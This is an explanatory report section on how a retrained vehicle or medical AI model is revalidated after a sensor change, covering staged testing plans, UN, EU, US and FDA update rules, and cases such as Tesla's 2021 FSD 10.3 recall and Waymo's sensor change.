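Suppose a company with 1,000 cars replaces a 70-degree front camera with a 110-degree one and fine-tunes its detector on recordings from both. The cities, labelling rules, lidar and planner stay the same. Before testing, the team freezes the detector's weights and writes down the conditions for proceeding. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Amount | Condition for going on |
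|---|---|---|
| Old-camera recordings | 10,000 labelled cases, both models | The team has reviewed every newly missed person |
| New-camera recordings | 3,000 labelled pedestrians in separate scenes, from cars with both cameras | No important class has got worse, and no one is newly missed within stopping distance |
| Rare cases | 474 new-camera scenes in each of ten categories | At most one miss per category, with a review of each |
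| Closed-loop runs | 3,000 simulated drives with each model | The team has explained and fixed every new collision |
| Silent running | 200,000 miles in 20 cars with both cameras | The team has reviewed every serious disagreement |
| Staged release | 10 cars, then 100, then 1,000 | No event on the stop list |
| Rollback | Rehearsed before the first release | Every car reaches a safe state |

If only cars with the new camera will receive the new model, a failure on a recording from the old camera does not have to stop the release, but the team should check whether the model also fails in the same situation with the new camera. If older cars will receive the model too, the failure counts as much as one on a recording from the new camera.

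The rare cases might include children half hidden by parked cars, people lying on the road and cyclists in rain at night. One miss in 474 scenes gives the same 1 percent limit as none in 300, but a good detector is more likely to pass if one miss is allowed. A detector that misses 0.1 percent of such people would pass all ten categories only 5 percent of the time under the 300-scene rule, and 42 percent of the time under the 474-scene rule. The team has to choose the rule before it sees any results, because otherwise it could keep adding scenes until the detector passes.

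Closed-loop runs include the planner and any safety monitor, because a better detector can still make the car less safe if the monitor misses its remaining mistakes. The simulated images have to pass the redrawing check described earlier, this time with the new lens.

During silent running, the old detector drives the car using the old camera, while the new one processes the new camera's images without controlling the car. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) says that logs from such runs should record the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for each decision. Logs that count failures without separating misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. If the old detector makes the car brake, the safe outcome does not show what would have happened with the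 new detector in control, so the team has to reconstruct that from the recording.

People should also label a random sample of moments when the detectors agree, since both may have missed the same person. If no serious miss is found in the 200,000 miles, the upper limit on the rate of serious misses is one per 67,000 miles, provided the checks would have found any that occurred. The team could also estimate the failure probability separately for each kind of situation, as *CUBICS* (2026) describes.

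The company can pace the staged release using Bishop and colleagues' "confidence horizon", the amount of further driving for which the risk of an accident stays below a chosen limit. The horizon grows as the cars drive safely. If the evidence supports another 60,000 miles, ten cars that each drive 200 miles a day would take 30 days to cover them, while 1,000 cars would take less than a third of a day. The first stage still exposes the public to a detector that has had little testing on the road, so the initial confidence has to come from the earlier steps. Even the full fleet would need almost four years to drive 275 million miles, and the company will have retrained the detector many times by then.

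Rollback is harder here than after an ordinary update, because the old detector would estimate distances incorrectly through the new lens. Until the company has a second approved model for the new camera, it needs another fallback, such as driving only where the lidar alone is sufficient or taking the cars out of service.

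## What do regulators require when a model is updated, and what has happened in practice?

The company with the new front camera set its own pass marks for the retrained detector, and most regulators would allow this. Their rules mainly cover who has to approve an update, what records the maker keeps and what happens if the update is dangerous. In countries that use UN vehicle rules, a carmaker needs approval for an update that affects an approved function. In the United States, it can release the update without waiting for approval, but must issue a recall if the update creates a safety defect. A medical device maker can ask the US regulator to approve a set of changes in advance.

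### Updates to approved cars

In the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to these vehicles. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the Spanish edition of the original text, defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system. A network's weights are digital data, so retraining a detector produces new software even if the code stays the same.

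For each update, the maker has to answer several questions and record the answers:

- Do the target vehicles have hardware and software that suit the update?
- Which other systems depend on the updated one?
- Could the update affect a system that has its own approval, such as automatic emergency braking?
- Do the existing test results still cover the vehicle?
- Could the update affect anything else the vehicle needs for safe operation?

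The hardest question about a retrained network is whether the old test results still apply, and the regulation gives no method for answering it. The maker must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation, but chooses the tests itself. If the change affects the approval, the maker must get an extension or a new approval from the authority.

Authorities check the maker's procedures more than individual updates. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the regulation as audit-based, with the agency examining the maker's management system and interviewing the people involved. The Dutch authority, RDW, also works by audit and, according to its *Software updates*, issues certificates for at most three years. An audit can establish that a company compares every new detector with the old one without showing whether the latest detector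 finds cyclists as well as its predecessor did.

*UN Regulation No. 156*, in the English text reposted by Glama, allows an over-the-air update that requires skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, only if a qualified person is present or in control. It also requires that the vehicle be able to return to its previous software or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted update. It is unclear whether an update counts as failed if it installs correctly but causes the perception model to miss more pedestrians.

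Amendments have since produced a newer version of the regulation, called the 01 series. *UN R156*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents, includes questions about the 01 series. These questions concern how makers number and declare software versions, not how they test those versions.

### Driverless vehicles in Europe

The EU has more detailed rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires the manufacturer to describe the sensors and their positions on the vehicle. Two vehicles belong to different types if they differ in features that "significantly influence" the performance of the driving system. Replacing a 70-degree front camera with a 110-degree one would probably make the vehicle a different type, but the regulation gives no threshold. Retraining the model with the same sensors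 is harder to classify.

Regulation 156 governs software updates. A manufacturer can obtain a new approval to distinguish the software on new vehicles from that on older ones, for example after a hardware change. The authority and manufacturer should then avoid repeating tests where possible. This permits partial revalidation, but the authority and manufacturer have to decide which earlier test results still apply.

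The authority can also run its own tests. One requirement is that a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. With the braking and reaction times the regulation assumes for similar emergencies, a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 60 km/h. A detector could lose the ability to recognise pedestrians more than 35 metres away and still pass. The test would therefore catch a collapse in pedestrian detection but could easily miss a moderate loss.

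The regulation suggests an overall safety limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may use other measures. By the rule of three used earlier, a maker would need about 30 million hours without a death to show this from driving records alone, or more than three years with 1,000 vehicles running continuously. The maker therefore has to rely largely on scenarios, simulation and argument. It also needs an audited safety management system and has to report safety-relevant events in service. The maker must be able to identify the software that was running during each event the vehicle records, such as a collision, which would help investigators link a series of crashes to one update.

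These vehicles have been rare partly because the EU's small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking, the first use for which the EU is lifting that limit.

### A UN rule for driverless vehicles

The UN's vehicle forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

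According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. This suits retrained networks in one respect, since a fixed set of track tests covers few of the situations in which an update can go wrong. But it also makes the quality of the evidence depend heavily on how closely an authority examines the maker's argument. The UN group already plans at least two rounds of amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs lists drafts for January 2028 and January 2029.

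A separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has applied to supervised driver assistance since September 2024. It has chapters on monitoring, validation and software identification.

### What the safety standards add

Several standards describe how to build a safety argument. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system fails to recognise a person in an unusual pose. Under this standard, makers should monitor vehicles in the field and revisit their analysis when they find new hazards or change the system. The EU's driverless rules require assessors to know an earlier version of the standard, so it has some influence on approvals.

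ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Its scope, as published by BSI, the British standards body, includes trained models and unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs as well as by faults. Safety work continues during operation, so a maker has to reassess the model when the data or the model changes. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a complete safety case, an analysis of how each change affects it, and measurements in service that would reveal a false assumption.

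Following these standards would push a team toward the kind of change-impact analysis that Picardi and colleagues describe. None of the standards sets a universal number of pedestrians or miles for retesting a detector. They are voluntary unless a law, contract or authority requires them.

### The Tesla update that braked for no reason

Under US law, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal standards and does not need approval before selling a car or updating its software. If it finds a safety defect, it must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and provide a remedy. This duty applies even when the carmaker delivers the remedy wirelessly, as NHTSA stressed in a letter quoted by InsideEVs.

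The best-documented withdrawal of a perception-related update involved Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, Tesla's supervised driver-assistance software. Tesla's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021):

| Date in October 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Saturday 23, late | Tesla released the update to its early-access group |
| Sunday 24, morning | Customers began to report false collision warnings and sudden braking |
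| Sunday, within hours | Tesla cancelled pending installations, and disabled the two functions or restored earlier software on affected cars |
| Sunday, by evening | Engineers reproduced the fault and wrote a correction |
| Monday 25, morning | Tesla began to install the corrected version |
| Tuesday 26 | Tesla decided to file a recall |

The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 customer reports that were or might have been related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. Every affected car had the corrected software or a later version by 12 November.

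The stated cause was a communication fault between two chips, rather than retraining. The update made the fault occur when a car woke from a mode in which one of the chips had been asleep. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently than they should have and sometimes produced negative speeds for other vehicles, which could trigger the warnings and the brakes.

The weights could therefore have been good even though the system's output was wrong. Testing the networks on recorded video in a data centre would probably have missed the fault, because it depended on waking a real car's computer from sleep. Full-system tests have to include such transitions as well as ordinary driving.

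The recall did not fix any cars, because Tesla was already sending out the correction when it decided to issue the recall. Its main benefit was a public record of the cause, the number of cars and the timing. Such a record exists only if the maker or NHTSA recognises a defect. Drivers notice sudden braking, but a small rise in missed pedestrians could continue for months without producing a clear pattern of complaints.

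### What happened when Tesla removed radar?

In May 2021, Tesla began building Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America without the forward radar, leaving cameras as the main sensors for driver assistance. It temporarily restricted some functions, for example by limiting the top speed for automatic steering.

NHTSA stopped showing check marks for four safety features, including automatic emergency braking, on Teslas built without radar. Fortune (2021) reported that, in response, Consumer Reports withdrew its safety rankings for some Teslas and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) removed its top award. The earlier results came from cars with radar and could not be assumed to hold for the new configuration, so these decisions did not show that the new cars were worse. IIHS later tested the camera-only system and restored the Model 3's award.

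In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into sudden, unexpected braking in about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The agency had received 354 complaints in nine months, or about one for every 1,200 cars. This figure can't show whether the missing radar was to blame, although the timing made it an obvious possible cause. The number of complaints depends on publicity and on how many owners report problems, some cars from those model years had radar, and the software was also changing. The figure also doesn't compare cars that differ only in whether they have radar.

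The crash tests and the complaints also concern different errors. A track test with a stationary target mainly checks for failures to brake, while owners were complaining about unnecessary braking. A sensor change can increase unnecessary braking without reducing the car's ability to brake when it should. Public official evidence therefore does not establish whether removing radar made these cars safer or more dangerous overall. A fair measurement would compare both versions on the same roads, with the same software where possible, and count both kinds of error.

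### Waymo's new sensors and Wayve's move between cars

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, changed far more of its hardware at once. Its sixth-generation system, presented in August 2024, cut the number of cameras from 29 to 13 and lidars from 5 to 4, and kept the number of radars at 6. Waymo said that knowledge from earlier generations would let it start driving without a person behind the wheel in about half the usual time. In February 2026, it announced that fully autonomous operation with the new system had begun.

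These are company statements about schedules and equipment. Waymo has also published a detailed comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. This is unusually strong evidence for an automated driving system, but it predates driverless operation with the sixth-generation sensors. To apply this evidence to the new vehicles, an assessor would need reason to believe that they are no worse than the earlier ones. Littlewood and colleagues showed how important that belief is. The public record does not include a matched test of the old and new sensors that reports losses by class and distance.

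Wayve, a British company, trains a single network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so its results concern a whole driving model rather than a perception model. In October 2026, Wayve and the carmaker Stellantis demonstrated the model in Turin on two very different prototypes, the small Fiat 500e and the Maserati Grecale SUV. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the companies said integration took less than four weeks per vehicle and needed no vehicle-specific code or high-definition maps. They had earlier tested the model on a Jeep Grand Cherokee.

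The demonstration makes it plausible that a broadly trained model can move between vehicles quickly, but it provides little evidence of how much performance the model lost in the move. A person supervised the driving, and the companies did not report the number of miles, interventions or missed objects, or a comparison with a model trained for each car. The four weeks covered integration but not validation. Stellantis plans to sell the system in North America in 2028, which leaves considerable time for validation and other remaining work.

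Walford also reports a more cautious approach by TIER IV, whose taxi and bus detectors were the source of much of the fine-tuning evidence above. The company is adapting its perception models to Saudi Arabia's desert heat and right-hand traffic, and will test buses in a controlled environment before they run on public roads.

### Releasing to a few cars first

A staged release limits the number of vehicles that receive a bad update before anyone notices. *Staged rollouts become safety evidence* (Sanghi, 2026), by a perception engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, describes the usual procedure. Engineers send the update to a small group of vehicles, watch a set of measurements for an agreed period and expand the release only if all of them stay within limits. They decide beforehand who can stop the release, and whether to restore the old software or issue a correction.

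Sanghi gives the example of a perception program that works correctly but runs slower on some hardware, so it drops out at moments that look random across a fleet. The checks he suggests include the time within which 95 percent of processing cycles finish and the number of restarts. Neither Regulation 156 nor ISO 24089, the international standard for vehicle software updates, prescribes this or any other release pattern.

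The Tesla case shows why group size matters. The 39 reports came from about one car in 300. If each car had the same independent chance of producing a report, the chance of at least one report would have been 28 percent in a first group of 100 cars and 96 percent in a group of 1,000. Automatic logs of sudden braking would probably have exposed the fault sooner than customer reports did.

A detector could miss more children without restarting more often or running more slowly, so the team would still need the comparisons and labelled samples described earlier. Sanghi's article draws on professional experience and gives no data on how often staged releases catch perception failures.

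### Approving medical changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. A maker normally needs a new review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a December 2022 law, the maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the agreed procedure.

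The FDA's final guidance, issued in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts. The first describes the changes. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

In a 2019 discussion paper that preceded the law, the FDA worked through the case of an app that analyses phone pictures of skin lesions for dermatologists. The maker wants to improve the algorithm and later support more phones. In the terms of today's plans, it would proceed roughly like this:

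1. It lists the permitted change: adding phones whose cameras meet stated minimum specifications.
2. It commits to a test with pictures from each new camera and a pass mark for accuracy.
3. It considers what could go wrong, such as a camera that alters the colour of a lesion.
4. When a new phone appears, it runs the agreed test and records the result.
5. If the app passes, the maker releases the update without another application. If it fails, the plan does not cover the release.

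An app that gives advice directly to patients would fall outside the plan, because the intended user would be different and a patient may respond to a wrong answer in ways that a dermatologist would not.

Suppose, for illustration, that the plan requires the app to find at least 85 percent of malignant lesions, with the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval above that mark. If the app finds 182 of 200 in pictures from the new phone, its score is 91 percent and the lower end is about 87, so it passes. If it finds 55 of 60, its score is slightly higher, about 92 percent, but the lower end is just below 85, so the maker needs more data.

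This arrangement handles a change of sensor better than the vehicle rules do, because the regulator sees the pass mark before anyone knows the result. It still depends on well-chosen tests, because an app can meet the pass mark despite many negative flips unless the plan also limits them.

### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act uses a similar idea. It requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change made after sale that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the maker specified in advance and included in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

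The Act therefore treats only some new sets of weights as new products. A hospital scanner program could keep its assessment if it were retrained for a listed scanner within limits assessed at the start. The same retraining might require a new assessment if it was unplanned and accuracy fell below the required level.

These duties will start applying to medical devices later than the Act's general start date of August 2026. The original text set 2 August 2027 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. As of December 2026, the duties do not yet apply under either date, but medical device law already does, and it has its own rules on significant changes.

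The Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to cars. Instead, the Commission has to take those requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore can't use the Act's exemption for planned changes to avoid a vehicle approval.

### May a model learn while in service?

UN vehicle experts have discussed AI updates since at least 2021, when a participant in a meeting recorded by GlobalAutoRegs named continuous learning in individual vehicles as an unresolved problem. The following year, the carmakers' representative agreed with the working group that a new version of AI software needs approval if it is relevant to a vehicle's type approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under the UN forum's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024),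 AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

Regulation 156 does not explicitly ban learning, but its record-keeping requirements make it impractical for each car to train its own model for approved functions. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, along with data such as its checksum, a short code calculated from the software that changes when the software does. The detector described earlier updates itself 4,500 times an hour, so each car would produce 4,500 new checksums an hour. Sending recordings from the fleet to a data centre, where engineers retrain and test one model for all cars, fits the rules much better.

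The medical rules are more open to continued learning. FDA guidance allows a plan to include automatic changes and changes that differ between sites, but the maker has to justify the extra risk. The AI Act also permits continued learning within planned limits, and requires makers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. US vehicle law does not generally ban continued learning, so a maker could, at its own risk, deploy a detector that keeps learning, but would have to recall it if it became unsafe.

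### One retrained detector under each regime

The table compares what the main regimes would probably catch if a maker retrained a detector for a new camera or scanner.

| Regime | Likely to catch | Left largely to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | An update sent to vehicles with the wrong hardware, or one without proper records | Deciding whether old test results still apply |
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | Failure in a standard crossing test, or a weak safety argument | Most scenarios and the detector's own pass marks |
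| US vehicle law | A defect that causes crashes or many complaints | All testing before release |
| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan, or one that fails an agreed test | Running the tests and reporting them accurately |
| EU AI Act, once it applies to medical devices | An unplanned change that breaks a requirement | Monitoring small losses within the planned limits |

A company could combine the strongest parts of these rules before any law requires it. Before retraining for the wider camera, it could write down the permitted change and the pass marks, as the FDA's plans require. It could give each set of weights a traceable version number, like those used for software under Regulation 156. It could also publish the cause and timing of any withdrawal in as much detail as the US recall system produced for Tesla.

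None of the regimes in the table appears to require a list of the cases that the old model passed and the new one fails. The regimes also depend on someone noticing that the product has changed. A change plan for the AI would not have covered the upgrade of the mammography machines in Grampian, because the AI's maker had changed nothing. The hospital would have needed the machines' supplier to agree to announce such upgrades, and it would have needed to test the AI on images from the upgraded machines before relying on it again.
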